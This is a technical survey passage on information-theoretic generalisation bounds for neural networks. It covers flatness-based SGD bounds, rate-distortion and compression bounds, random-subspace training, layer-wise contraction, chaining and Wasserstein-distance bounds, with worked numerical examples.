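Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, simplified the bound by removing the term for changes in the population gradient. This leaves a trajectory term, which adds up the gradient variance over all the steps, and a flatness term, which is the penalty. For small noise, they approximate the penalty using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Adding noise of variance v to every weight raises the average loss by about v/2 times the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all d directions. They assume that noise does not lower the population loss, so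 the bound remains valid when they leave out the population half of the penalty.

With noise of variance σ² at every step, the bound has the form A/σ + Bσ², where A comes from the gradient variance and B from the trace. It is smallest when σ³ = A/(2B). For a loss between 0 and 1 this gives

gap ≤ (3/2)·[(η²T/(4n)) · (sum of gradient variances) · (Hessian trace)]^(1/3).

The trace is the average curvature multiplied by d, so it stays small in a large network only if most directions are almost flat. Experiments suggest that trained networks often have a few sharp directions and a great many flat ones. If a network has a million parameters and 100 directions have a curvature of 10, those directions contribute 1,000 to the trace. The other directions add about 10 if each has a curvature of 0.00001, but about 10,000 if each has a curvature of 0.01, which is still a thousand times flatter than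 the sharp ones. For the trace not to grow with d, the average curvature has to fall at least as fast as 1/d.

Wang and Mao found two models in which this happens. For linear regression with squared error and inputs of length 1, the trace is exactly 1, however many weights there are. The second model is a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. Only the first layer is trained, and the output is divided by the square root of the width. The trace is then the fraction of hidden units that are active, which can't exceed 1. Both results depend on the scaling. If each input coordinate had a fixed size instead, the squared length of the input would grow with the number of coordinates, and so would the trace. In the Gaussian mean problem, the curvature is 2 in every direction, so the trace is 2d and no choice of weights can reduce it.

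They also estimated the bound for a small fully connected network on MNIST and for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. The bound followed the trend of the true gap as they changed the share of random labels. Both the bound and the gap fell as the networks became wider, the opposite of what one would expect from the parameter count. Their analysis also suggested a training method that averages the loss over small random perturbations of the weights. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 categories, this method raised the accuracy of the VGG16 network from 72.2% to 75.1%. The improvement supports the idea that flat solutions generalise better, but gives little information about how tight the bound is.

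### When the bound moves the wrong way

A bound that tracks changes in width and label noise may still fail to track other changes. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, tested this by varying the batch size and learning rate of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For each setting, they trained six models from the same starting weights, each on a different sixth of the training images. They measured the generalisation gap in cross-entropy, the smooth loss used in training, and capped the loss so that the theory would apply.

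As the batch size fell, the true generalisation gap shrank, but Wang and Mao's bound rose. The solutions became flatter, and the bound's flatness term moved roughly in the right direction. The trajectory term rose, however, because smaller batches give noisier gradients and the bound adds up that noise at every step.

Neu and colleagues' version with a general noise covariance could in principle put the noise along flat directions. Peng and colleagues identify two difficulties. Different runs end in places with different sharp directions, so a single covariance has to compromise between them. The covariance matrix also has on the order of d² entries, and choosing them to suit six trained networks would severely overfit, so the estimated bound would look better than the true one.

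Their solution is to let the perturbation depend on the individual run. Before adding Gaussian noise, they shift each network's final weights by an amount that may depend on its training set, its random seed and its whole path. They call the result an omniscient trajectory because constructing it requires knowing everything about the run. The bound now has penalties for both the shift and the noise, and its information term depends on how much the shifted weights still vary between runs. Moving every run to the average of all runs would remove all information about the training sets, but the bound would then include a penalty for the resulting change in the losses.

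The best compromise is to move a long way in flat directions and only a little in sharp ones. Apart from a correction for the gradients, the formula removes a fraction κ/(κ + h) of a run's deviation from the average in a direction with curvature h. κ is proportional to an adjustable number λ, which sets the weight given to reducing the information. With κ = 1, the shift removes about 99% of the deviation where the curvature is 0.01 and about 1% where it is 100. The theory therefore predicts a small generalisation gap when runs differ most in the flattest directions. The same construction gives a bound for convex problems.

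In the experiments, the new bound was only a few per cent above the true gap and, like the gap, fell with the batch size. It also tracked the effects of label noise, width, depth and weight decay, while some of the older bounds did not reflect the benefit of weight decay. The table compares the size of the trajectory term, before division by σ, and the noise that minimises each bound. The last column assumes 10,000 steps, the order of magnitude that Peng and colleagues give for these runs.

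| Bound | Trajectory term, order of magnitude | Average best noise variance per step | Accumulated noise per weight (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Mao | 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 |
| Neu and colleagues, equal noise in all directions | 10⁻² | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 |
| Peng and colleagues, λ = 10⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001 |

The first improvement comes from considering only the final weights. Summing variances along the training path counts all the gradient noise, even though noise from different steps partly cancels. The second improvement comes from the shift. The trajectory term still changes in the wrong direction when the learning rate changes, probably because larger steps spread the final weights further apart, but it is now too small to affect the total.

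The last column matters because all three calculations use a quadratic approximation for the effect of noise. When Peng and colleagues included the population Hessian in the older bounds, its trace was far larger than that of the training Hessian. The estimated flatness penalty became negative, and choosing the best σ would have given a bound of minus infinity. They suspect that the approximation breaks down for such large noise. Their own bound needs much less noise, so the approximation should be more accurate, but the theorem still has a remainder that can grow as d² times the square of the noise variance.

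Very large values of λ reveal a simpler explanation than flatness for the tight numbers. At λ = 10⁹, the shift removes nearly all of the deviation in every direction unless some curvature is around a billion, so each run moves almost exactly to the average weights. The average does not depend on any one training set, so its expected gap is zero. The penalty for the shift is the trained network's gap minus the shifted network's gap, which is then almost exactly the true gap. At this setting, the bound is therefore little more than the statement that the gap is no larger than itself plus a small amount.

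Peng and colleagues report that, in their experiments, the product of the trajectory and flatness terms almost vanishes, and the penalty for the shift makes up nearly all of the bound. That penalty relies heavily on the gradients of the population loss, which they had to estimate from held-out images. They name this reliance as the bound's main limitation. Because of it, the bound cannot certify a network from its training data alone. They suggest that future work might also use information-theoretic means to bound the population gradients and Hessians, instead of measuring them.

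## Projecting and compressing the weights

Compressing trained weights, like adding noise to them, produces a surrogate that contains less information about the training set. If a network behaves almost the same after we round its weights, or replace its d weights with k numbers where k is much smaller than d, we can calculate the information term for the compressed network. The bound then needs an extra term for the error that compression introduces. Some of these bounds need only the training data, which avoids the main objection to bounds that depend on held-out losses or gradients.

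### Rate and distortion

Rate-distortion theory studies how much information it takes to describe something to a given accuracy. The rate is the amount of information in the description, and the distortion is the error. For example, an exact description of a number between 0 and 1 can take infinitely many bits. But one bit is enough to record whether the number is in the lower or upper half, and the midpoint of that half is within 0.25 of the number.

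Sefidgaran, Gohari and colleagues (2022), in *Rate-Distortion Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Learning Algorithms*, applied this theory to learning. Their distortion is the change in the generalisation gap, not the distance that the weights move. Let R(ε) be the least information about S that a compressed version of the weights can carry if its expected gap differs from the original gap by at most ε. For a σ-sub-Gaussian loss,

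|E[L(W) − L(W,S)]| ≤ √(2σ²R(ε)/n) + ε.

The first term is the input-output bound for the compressed network, and ε accounts for the difference between the original and compressed networks. When ε = 0, W can be left unchanged, so the bound is never worse than the input-output bound.

Nobody can compute R(ε) in general, because it involves a search over every possible compression and depends on the unknown gap. A Lipschitz loss makes the problem easier because it changes by at most L times the distance between two weight vectors. Moving the weights by an average distance D therefore changes the expected gap by at most 2LD, with one LD from the training loss and the other from the population loss. The rate then depends only on how the trained weights are distributed, not on their relationship to S.

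The sample average of Gaussian points shows the benefit. Take n = 10,000 points in d = 10 dimensions, with variance 1 in each coordinate, and any loss between 0 and 1 with L = 1. The information I(W;S) is infinite, but the standard rate formula for a Gaussian gives finite bounds:

| Typical distance between W and its compressed version | Rate, nats | Information term | Distortion term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
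| 0 | infinite | infinite | 0 | infinite |
| 0.001 | 34.5 | 0.042 | 0.002 | 0.044 |
| 0.004 | 20.7 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | 11.5 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.044 |
| 0.032 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

In the last row, the compressed version is the true mean, which contains no information about the sample. The best compromise is in the middle, but both terms grow in proportion to √d, so the best bound would be ten times larger with 1,000 coordinates. Because the sample average varies equally in every direction, no compression scheme can describe it with only a few numbers.

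Sefidgaran and colleagues' version of this example gives a bound of order d/n, but it assumes that the loss changes by at most a constant times the squared distance between weight vectors. Only a loss that does not depend on the weights can satisfy this everywhere. If we split a move between two weight vectors into N equal steps, the assumption limits the total change to 1/N of what it allows for a single step, and N can be as large as we like.

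Compression helps more when the trained weights vary along only a few directions. Sefidgaran and colleagues capture this with the rate-distortion dimension, which measures how fast the rate grows as the allowed distortion shrinks. Weights that lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface have a dimension of at most k, however large d is. The expected gap is then at most √(4σ²k log(nL²)/n) for large enough n, though the theorem gives no explicit threshold for n.

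### Rates for a single training run

These bounds concern the average gap. Sefidgaran and colleagues also prove a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. It adds only log(1/δ) to the rate, whereas Xu and Raginsky's version multiplied the information by 1/δ. But it requires the algorithm to be compressible under every joint distribution of training set and weights whose KL divergence from the true one is at most log(1/δ). For example, if an algorithm memorises its data once in every n runs, the distribution in which it always memorises has a divergence of log n from the true one, so the bound has to account for memorisation when δ is 1/n or less.

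Sefidgaran and Zaidi (2023), in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds via Variable-Size Compressibility*, let the rate depend on the training set and weights of the actual run. A run that ends at easily described weights then gets a smaller bound than one that ends at unusual weights. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

√((R(S,W) + log(√(2n)/δ))/(2n − 1) + ε).

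Here ε limits the change in the squared gap, which is why it appears inside the square root. With ε = 0, one valid choice of R(S,W) is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities of W, the one under the algorithm divided by the one under a reference distribution fixed in advance. This gives a known PAC-Bayes bound for a single draw of the weights. If a deterministic algorithm returns rounded weights that have probability 1/1000 under the reference distribution, R(S,W) is log 1000, or 6.9 nats.

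They also extended the bound to the whole training path and tested it on two CIFAR-10 networks, a fully connected one with 6.3 million parameters and a convolutional one with 1.1 million. After each network had fitted all its training images, they recorded ten more passes through the data and estimated how well the path compressed. Higher learning rates gave more compressible paths and smaller generalisation gaps. The convolutional network also had a more compressible path and generalised better.

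This is evidence that compressibility and generalisation are correlated, but the calculated values are not valid upper bounds. Sefidgaran and Zaidi left out a coefficient because it is hard to estimate. It measures how strongly the path depends on the training set, which is the dependence the theory is supposed to limit. They also estimated the rate for small random groups of weights and scaled it up to the full network, which makes the result depend on the parameter count again.

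### Training in a random subspace

One can restrict training instead of compressing the network afterwards. Nadjahi and colleagues draw a random d × k matrix Θ whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. They keep Θ fixed and train only a vector W′ of k numbers. The network's weights are W = ΘW′. The network still has d weights and the same architecture, but training can move the weights only within a k-dimensional subspace. Li and others had shown in 2018 that networks could often keep most of their performance with k about a hundred times smaller than d.

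For a fixed Θ, training is an ordinary learning algorithm with k parameters, so the input-output bound applies. Averaging over Θ gives, for a loss between 0 and 1,

|E[L(W) − L(W,S)]| ≤ E_Θ[√(I_Θ(W′;S)/(2n))],

where I_Θ is the mutual information with the subspace held fixed. Θ itself costs nothing, because the algorithm draws it without looking at the data.

Nadjahi and colleagues conclude that this bound is never looser than the input-output bound for W, but their proof assumes that the subspace gives no further information about S once W is known, which isn't true in general. In the Gaussian mean problem with k between 2 and d − 1, W is only one vector in the subspace, and knowing the whole subspace would narrow down the sample average further. The new bound's real advantage is that W′ has k coordinates instead of d.

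Suppose that W′ has length at most b and that the algorithm rounds it to a grid fine enough that rounding moves it by at most 1/√n. The grid has at most (2b√(kn))^k points, so the information is at most k log(2b√(kn)) nats. For fixed b, the generalisation bound therefore grows as √(k log(kn)/n). The table uses b = 10 and n = 50,000, and its last row has as many dimensions as the MNIST network that Nadjahi and colleagues trained.

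| k | Limit on the information, nats | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,071 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 11,900 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 130,000 | 1.14 |
| 199,210 | 2,890,000 | 5.4 |

A smaller k can also make the network worse. In the Gaussian mean problem, projecting the sample average onto a random k-dimensional subspace reduces the gap from 2d/n to 2k/n. But if the true mean has length r, the projection removes (1 − k/d)r² of its squared length on average, and this adds to the population loss. With d = 100 and k = 10, the average loss is 90% of that squared length. Nadjahi and colleagues set the true mean to zero, so the projection does no harm in their example.

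Even there, the bound still depends on d. Nadjahi and colleagues combine projection with the individual-sample method, which keeps the information finite, but the squared loss still fluctuates in all d coordinates. Their bound is about √(2dk/n). For d = 100, k = 1 and n = 10,000, this is 0.14, while the true gap is 0.0002. A loss between 0 and 1 avoids this problem because its fluctuations cannot grow with d.

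### Sliced mutual information

Projection also makes information easier to estimate. Sliced mutual information is the average information between random low-dimensional projections of two variables. The original version used one-dimensional projections, and *k-Sliced Mutual Information* (Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) generalised it to k dimensions. Nadjahi and colleagues use a version that projects only the weights. It is estimated by measuring the information between the k projected coordinates and a training example for each random subspace, then averaging over subspaces. How quickly the estimate improves with more samples depends on k, because the estimator never uses the full d-dimensional weight vector.

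Sliced information can differ from the information in the subspace bound. Sliced information is computed from weights that are trained without regard to Θ and then projected, whereas subspace training produces a W′ that depends on Θ. The two quantities agree when estimating a Gaussian mean, where the best W′ is the projection of the sample average.

Low sliced information also does not imply that the full weights contain little information. Suppose one weight out of 1,000 carries a signal about the data with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, and the other 999 are unrelated noise of about the same size as the signal. The full vector contains 2.3 nats about the signal, but a random one-dimensional projection contains only about 0.0005, because it mixes the useful weight with the others. *Curse of Slicing*, a 2026 conference paper by Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, calls sliced information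 a deceptive measure of statistical dependence. The generalisation bound still holds with the projected information, provided that the network under study has the projected weights.

Mutual information remains hard to estimate unless k is small. One common estimator, based on distances between neighbouring samples, failed in Nadjahi and colleagues' experiments for any k above 2. In their MNIST experiments, they used MINE, the neural estimator discussed earlier, with 100 samples of W′ for each of 30 subspaces. Each sample requires a training run, so each value of k requires 3,000 runs. MINE can also underestimate mutual information, so a generalisation bound calculated from its estimates is not guaranteed to hold.

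### Counting bits

A code length avoids this problem because it is always an upper limit. If a code can store W′ in a certain number of bits on average, W′ cannot contain more information than that about the training set. Nadjahi and colleagues shortened the code with a method from *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022). The method replaces each of the k trained numbers with the nearest of a few permitted values, called levels, and adjusts the levels during training. A code then gives common levels shorter descriptions than rare ones.

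With ℓ levels, the complete description takes at most

⌈kH⌉ + ℓ(16 + ⌈log₂ k⌉) + 2 bits,

where the brackets mean rounding up and H is the average number of bits per number, −Σ p_j log₂ p_j, for levels with frequencies p_j. The second term stores each level to 16-bit precision, together with how often it occurs.

For example, let k = 1,000 and suppose that four levels occur with frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Then H is 1.75 bits, and the k numbers take 1,750 bits. Each level adds 16 bits for its value and 10 for its frequency, or 104 bits for all four. With the final 2 bits, the total is 1,856 bits, or 1,287 nats. For 50,000 training examples, the bound on the gap is √(1,287/100,000) = 0.11.

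The next table compares this with other ways of storing the 656,810 weights of Nadjahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

| What the code stores | Bits | Bound on the gap, n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All 656,810 weights at 32 bits each | 21,017,920 | 12.1 |
| All 656,810 weights at 1 bit each | 656,810 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 numbers at the four levels above | 17,622 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each | 32,000 | 0.47 |
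| 1,000 numbers at the four levels above | 1,856 | 0.11 |

Rounding alone leaves the bound vacuous, even at one bit per weight. Projecting the weights to k = 1,000 dimensions is enough to make the bound non-vacuous, and rounding them as well makes it about four times smaller. The code does not need to include the projection matrix Θ, which would have 657 million entries if stored in full, because Θ is independent of the data. Trying ten values of k and keeping the best adds at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the code length.

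The same code can also provide a guarantee for a single trained network. Using 1,287 nats as the rate in Sefidgaran and Zaidi's formula with ε = 0 gives a bound of 0.114 that holds with 99% probability, hardly larger than the bound on the average. This works because the code assigns a fixed length to every possible W′ before training starts.

### Experiments on image classifiers

Nadjahi and colleagues tested subspace training with code lengths on two fully connected networks, each with two hidden layers of 200 units. The MNIST network had 199,210 parameters and the CIFAR-10 network had 656,810. They tried several values of k, including the dimensions that Li and others had reported as sufficient for good performance. For suitable k, the bounds on classification error were below 1 and the networks kept their test performance. Using more levels on MNIST raised both the true gap and the bound.

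They also trained a network with 10,903 parameters on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and estimated the information directly with MINE. They varied the number of dimensions from 5 to 100. Ten dimensions were enough for more than 95% accuracy, and 50 gave the best accuracy on both training and test data. All the estimated bounds were non-vacuous.

The bound on the gap is a poor guide to k unless the training error is added to it. In logistic regression with 21 weights, reducing k lowered both the gap and the bound but raised the test error, because the restricted model could no longer separate the classes as well. Suppose a network has a training error of 10% with k = 1,000 and 2% with k = 10,000. With the code lengths in the table, the sum, which is an upper bound on the population error, is about 21% for the smaller subspace and 37% for the larger one. Choosing k to minimise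 this sum would therefore select the smaller subspace even if the larger one has a much lower test error.

Nadjahi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are looser than those that use extra data, such as supersample bounds or PAC-Bayes bounds with a reference distribution learned from data. They left combining projection with CMI for later work, and a 2025 bound combines them.

### Weights near the subspace

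Restricting the weights to a subspace can harm the network, so Nadjahi and colleagues also allow them to lie outside it. The surrogate is the projection of W onto the subspace, rounded so that it moves by at most 1/√n. For a loss between 0 and C that is Lipschitz with constant L, the gap is at most

2L·(average distance from W to the subspace + 1/√n) + C·√(k log(2M√(kn))/(2n)),

where M is the greatest length of the projected weights. The first part is the distortion, and the second replaces the information with the number of possible rounded vectors. Nobody needs to estimate information or actually round the weights.

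The weights of an ordinary network would be far from the subspace. Projecting a typical vector of d = 1,794,000 weights onto k = 1,000 random dimensions keeps only 1/1,794 of its squared length. Training therefore has to pull the weights towards the subspace, so Nadjahi and colleagues add a penalty on the weights' distance from it, multiplied by an adjustable number λ.

They tested this on a three-layer network of that size, trained on 1,000 MNIST images. Larger values of λ lowered both the generalisation gap and the bound. But high λ combined with small k raised the training and test losses, since the network was then almost the same as one trained inside the subspace. They single out λ = 10 with k = 1,000 as giving a tighter bound with satisfactory training and test errors.

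The bound for that combination is still vacuous under ordinary assumptions. The experiment used cross-entropy with predicted probabilities kept above 0.0001, so the loss cannot exceed 9.2. With k = n = 1,000 and M = 1, the second part of the bound is already 18, and it falls below 9.2 only if the projected weights have a total length below 0.004. With 50,000 images, the second part would be 2.8, still higher than the cross-entropy of 2.3 from guessing evenly among ten digits.

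The distortion part is also a problem because the Lipschitz constant can be very large for deep networks. In Nadjahi and colleagues' calculation for a network with q layers, the constant contains the factor m^(q−1), where m is the most that any layer's weight matrix can stretch its input. For m = 2, this factor is 4 with three layers but about 524,000 with twenty. The constant also includes the length of the largest input, which can reach 28 for an MNIST image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Nadjahi and colleagues limited m by shrinking the weight matrices after each training step. Keeping m at or below 1 would stop the growth with depth, but it would also restrict what the network can learn.

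### What replaces the parameter count

If the loss is bounded and the network stays in the subspace, the code-length bound depends on k and the number of bits per coordinate, but not on d. The bound is useful only if the subspace is small and still contains a network with low training loss. The smallest k for which the subspace contains such a network is the intrinsic dimension of the problem.

Geometry may explain why the intrinsic dimension may stay the same as a network grows. In three-dimensional space, a random plane usually meets a given line, but a random line usually misses it. More generally, a random flat subspace of dimension k should usually meet a flat set of solutions when k is at least the set's co-dimension, the number of independent conditions that define it. Redundant weights increase the total number of weights, d, and the dimension of the solution set by the same amount,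 so the co-dimension does not change. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) develops this idea using a generalised notion of co-dimension.

When only the first coordinate affects the loss in the Gaussian mean problem, there is just one condition to meet, so a single random direction is enough. A random direction in d dimensions has a first component of only about 1/√d, so W′ must have a length of about √d to change the first coordinate by 1. The parameter count enters the counting formula only inside the logarithm, through this length. For a million coordinates and 50,000 examples, the formula gives roughly 13 nats, and the bound is 0.011 for a loss between 0 and 1.

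*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* proves a similar bound that does not depend on d and grows only logarithmically with the length of the weights. The proof covers the subspace with a fine grid and bounds the gap at every grid point at once, as in classical learning theory, so it obtains the same kind of dependence on k without using mutual information. A bound based on code length can still be tighter when the trained numbers take only a few common values.

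The intrinsic dimension depends on the data. Lotfi and colleagues note that harder tasks require larger subspaces. The code in the worked example is 1,287 nats long, enough to record about 560 random labels from ten categories. A network that memorised 50,000 such labels would need a far longer code, and its bound would be vacuous.

None of these theorems implies that real image tasks will have a small intrinsic dimension. Researchers measure it by training networks in subspaces of different sizes, and the result depends on the data, the architecture and the level of performance they require. Similar compression methods have since produced bounds for language models, but there too researchers observe only after training that a short description exists. In both cases, the bounds replace the parameter count with a smaller number that fits the facts better, but why that number is small still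 needs an explanation.

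## Bounds built on layers, chaining and distances

Each layer of a network can discard details of its input, so the output may retain only a small part of the information in a training example. He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, used this to derive a bound for each layer. Other researchers consider the whole weight vector but measure its dependence on the training set at several resolutions, or with a measure other than mutual information.

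### Information at each layer

A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers it outputs for that input. For each layer, the bound of He and colleagues is the average over training examples of √(2σ²(A + B)). A is the information that the later layers' weights contain about the example's representation and label. B is the KL divergence between the distribution of this representation and label for a training example and their distribution for a new example. Both A and B are calculated with the weights up to that layer taken as known.

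Before the first layer, B is zero and A is I(W;Z_i), which gives the individual-sample bound. After the last layer there are no later weights, so A is zero and B compares the network's outputs on training and new examples. By the data-processing inequality, the bound never increases from one layer to the next, so it is tightest after the last layer. Suppose a classifier outputs only a label, makes no training errors and mislabels 9% of new examples, with the errors spread evenly over the classes. B is log(1/0.91), or 0.094 nats, and the bound on the gap is 0.22. Like the bounds based on predictions, this one can't be calculated without knowing how the network performs on new data.

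Even the last bound can be infinite if the network outputs exact probabilities instead of a label. When training is deterministic and the data are continuous, the weights may identify the training set. The output for a training example must then be one of n known values, while the output for a new example can fall anywhere in a range.

He and colleagues worked out the bound exactly for a problem with two classes, whose inputs have Gaussian distributions in p dimensions with opposite means. The network is linear except for a final function that squeezes its output to between −1 and 1. The algorithm multiplies each training input by its label, +1 or −1, and chooses weight matrices whose product is the average of the results. For squared error, the bound after a given layer is

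2√(r(log(n/(n − 1)) − 1/n) + p/n),

where r is the average rank of the product of the weight matrices so far, meaning the number of independent input directions that still affect the representation. The rank is p at the input and 1 at the output, so the bound does fall. But r is multiplied by only about 1/(2n²), while the term p/n stays the same. With p = 100 and n = 1,000, the bound falls from 0.6326 to 0.6325. Adding more layers does not improve the final figure either, because a single output has rank 1 at any depth.

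### Contraction and depth

The contraction coefficient of a layer is the largest fraction of the KL divergence between any two input distributions that can remain after the layer is applied. If each of ten layers had a coefficient of 0.8, at most 11% of the divergence would remain at the output.

He and colleagues note, however, that the coefficient is 1 for a deterministic layer. If a layer passes on 50 of its 100 inputs and ignores the rest, two distributions that differ only in the 50 it passes on are as easy to tell apart after the layer as before it. Discarding most of the input therefore doesn't guarantee any contraction.

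This undermines a stronger claim by Zhang, Liu and Tao (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning*. They multiplied the input-output bound by η^(q/2), where q is the number of layers and η is below 1, and concluded that the gap shrinks exponentially with depth. Their proof assumes that a layer contracts whenever its weight matrix has a lower rank than its number of inputs, which they argue is true of convolutional and pooling layers. The layer in the example above meets this condition, yet its coefficient is 1. Even if every layer loses some information on a particular dataset, the loss need not be exponential, because later layers can lose less. If layer k keeps a fraction 1 − 1/(k + 1)² of the information it receives, half of the original information survives infinitely many layers. Zhang, Liu and Tao acknowledge that losing information makes the training data harder to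 fit, and that an infinitely deep network of the kind they describe could only guess.

Randomness in the layers does produce contraction. If dropout switches off each of a layer's m units with probability δ, the coefficient is 1 − δ^m. In the worst case, a single surviving unit can distinguish the two distributions, so dropout removes the difference only when it switches off every unit. With δ = 0.5 and ten units per layer, the coefficient is 0.999, and halving the information would take about 710 layers. With 100 units per layer, it would take about 10^30 layers.

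Adding Gaussian noise to each layer's output has a similar effect, but the theorem requires activation functions with a limited range, which excludes ReLU. For 100 units with outputs between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives a coefficient within two trillionths of 1. Lowering the coefficient to about 0.5 requires a standard deviation of 10, which is ten times the range of the outputs. Dropout and noise contract only the information about the inputs. The labels do not pass through the network, so the bound still includes all the information that the weights carry about them.

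He and colleagues also considered networks whose weights can take only finitely many values, so that the storage ceiling limits the information. They started with a network of 10 inputs, 20 hidden units and 2 outputs, and inserted another hidden layer after the inputs. The bound fell if the new layer was narrow enough, and was lowest when it had a single unit. But the narrower network also has fewer parameters. The original has 240 weights, and the version with m extra units has 30m + 40, which is 70 when m = 1. A one-unit layer also reduces every input to a single number, which could make the training loss much worse. He and colleagues attributed the minimum at one unit to their worst-case limit on the information.

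They found a similar advantage for depth with the Gibbs algorithm, which draws weights with probability proportional to a fixed prior times exp(−β × training loss). For a loss between 0 and 1 and n training examples, the generalisation gap is at most β/(4n), and contraction can reduce this further. The parameter count does not appear in the bound, but β must be large enough for the algorithm to find good weights. If good weights have a prior probability of e^−1000, β must be about 1,000 or more. With 50,000 examples, the bound before contraction is then at least 0.005.

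The analysis favours deep, narrow networks, but wide networks often generalise well too, as in Wang and Mao's experiments with SGD. He and colleagues leave open how widely their finding applies. They note that changing the architecture also changes the information in the weights, which may rise even as the contraction coefficients fall. Their numerical examples do not include a deep network trained on real data.

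### Chaining: one resolution after another

The rate-distortion bounds use weights compressed to one chosen resolution and add a term for the compression error. *Chaining Mutual Information and Tightening Generalization Bounds* (Asadi, Abbe and Verdú, 2018) instead sums contributions from successively finer resolutions, so no error term remains.

Divide the possible weights into cells, so that within a cell the loss on any example stays within r of the loss at the cell's centre. Let W_r be the cell that contains W. For a loss between 0 and 1, start with r = 1/2 and keep halving r, splitting each cell into smaller ones. The bound is then

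E[gap] ≤ Σ r·√(18·I(W_r;S)/n), summed over r = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …

In the step from r = 1/4 to r = 1/8, the centre of the coarse cell is within 1/4 of W in loss and the centre of the fine cell is within 1/8, so the losses at the two centres differ by at most 3/8 on any example. For a fixed pair of centres, the difference between their gaps is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and is sub-Gaussian with parameter 3/(8√n). The pair depends on S, but the fine cell determines the coarse one, so the pair carries only I(W_{1/8};S) nats of information about S. By Russo and Zou's inequality, the step changes the expected gap by at most (3/8)·√(2·I(W_{1/8};S)/n), which is the term for r = 1/8. The chain starts from a centre that is the same for every training set, so the expected gap there is zero.

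As r shrinks, I(W_r;S) approaches I(W;S), which may be infinite. The sum can still be finite because each term is multiplied by r. Asadi and colleagues show this with a noisy version of the earlier example in which W is a direction in the plane. The algorithm receives a single Gaussian point and outputs its exact direction with probability ε, and otherwise a random direction. The bias is the average component of the point along the output direction. The mutual information I(W;S) is infinite for any ε above zero, but once the cells are small, halving them adds only about 0.693ε nats to I(W_r;S), so the sum is finite.

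| ε | True bias | Chained information bound | Classical chaining | Ordinary information bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 0.063 | 1.10 | 19.0 | infinite |
| 1/100 | 0.0125 | 0.24 | 19.0 | infinite |
| 1/400 | 0.0031 | 0.061 | 19.0 | infinite |

Classical chaining, which is much older, ignores the algorithm and counts all the cells. If the algorithm always reports the exact direction, the chained information bound is no better. Bu and colleagues note that both bounds are then 19.0, while the true bias is 1.25. *Chained Generalisation Bounds* (2022) extends chaining to other information-theoretic bounds and finds no general rule for when it helps. Chaining works best when the learned weights are concentrated in a small region.

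The bound depends on the parameter count through the number of cells, known as the covering number. In d dimensions, halving r multiplies this number by roughly 2^d, which raises the maximum possible information by about 0.693d nats. If the weights lie in a ball of radius 1 and the loss changes no faster than the weights do, classical chaining gives a bound of about 9√(d/n). Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would then take about 8,700 examples per parameter. The chained information bound is useful for large d only if the algorithm's output contains far less information about S than the number of cells allows.

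Asadi and colleagues prove that this happens when the algorithm nearly always ends in a small part of the weight space. For example, suppose the small part has e^10 cells at some resolution and the rest has e^1000. If the algorithm ends in the small part 99% of the time, the limit on the information falls from 1,000 nats to about 20. They were thinking of linear models, where SGD converges to solutions with a small norm. To apply the result to a deep network, one would first have to find such a part of the weight space.

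Dividing up the weight space of a deep network is also hard, because the cells depend on the largest difference between two networks' losses over every possible example, and that maximum is difficult to find. A regular grid over the weights would be simpler, but it would put networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units in different cells. After choosing the cells, one would still have to estimate I(W_r;S) at every resolution. Asadi and colleagues did not test their bound on a neural network. *Stochastic Chaining and Strengthened Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2022) replaces the fixed cells with random approximations of W and uses two examples to show that this avoids some of the difficulties.

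### Wasserstein distance

KL divergence depends only on the ratio between two probabilities, not on how far apart the outcomes are. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues explain that this can make a bound vacuous if an algorithm even occasionally returns weights that have zero probability under the reference distribution. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If one algorithm always returns 0 and another always returns 0.001, the KL divergence between their output distributions is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.001.

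Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and colleagues (2021), in *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Wasserstein Distance*, assume the loss is Lipschitz with constant L and bound the gap by L times an average Wasserstein distance. The average is over training examples, and each distance is between the distribution of W given that example and the overall distribution of W. *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* (2018) had already given a similar bound for losses that are both Lipschitz and bounded.

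This bound can be finite for deterministic training, and it is nearly exact when W is the sample average of Gaussian points and the loss is the unsquared distance from W to a point. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, the true gap and the bound are both about 0.0010, while a version that conditions on the whole training set gives 0.14. In one dimension, the gap is 0.00008 and the individual-sample information bound is 0.01. Knowing one example moves the expected sample average by about 1/n. The information bound in effect measures this movement relative to the average's spread of 1/√n, which greatly overstates its importance.

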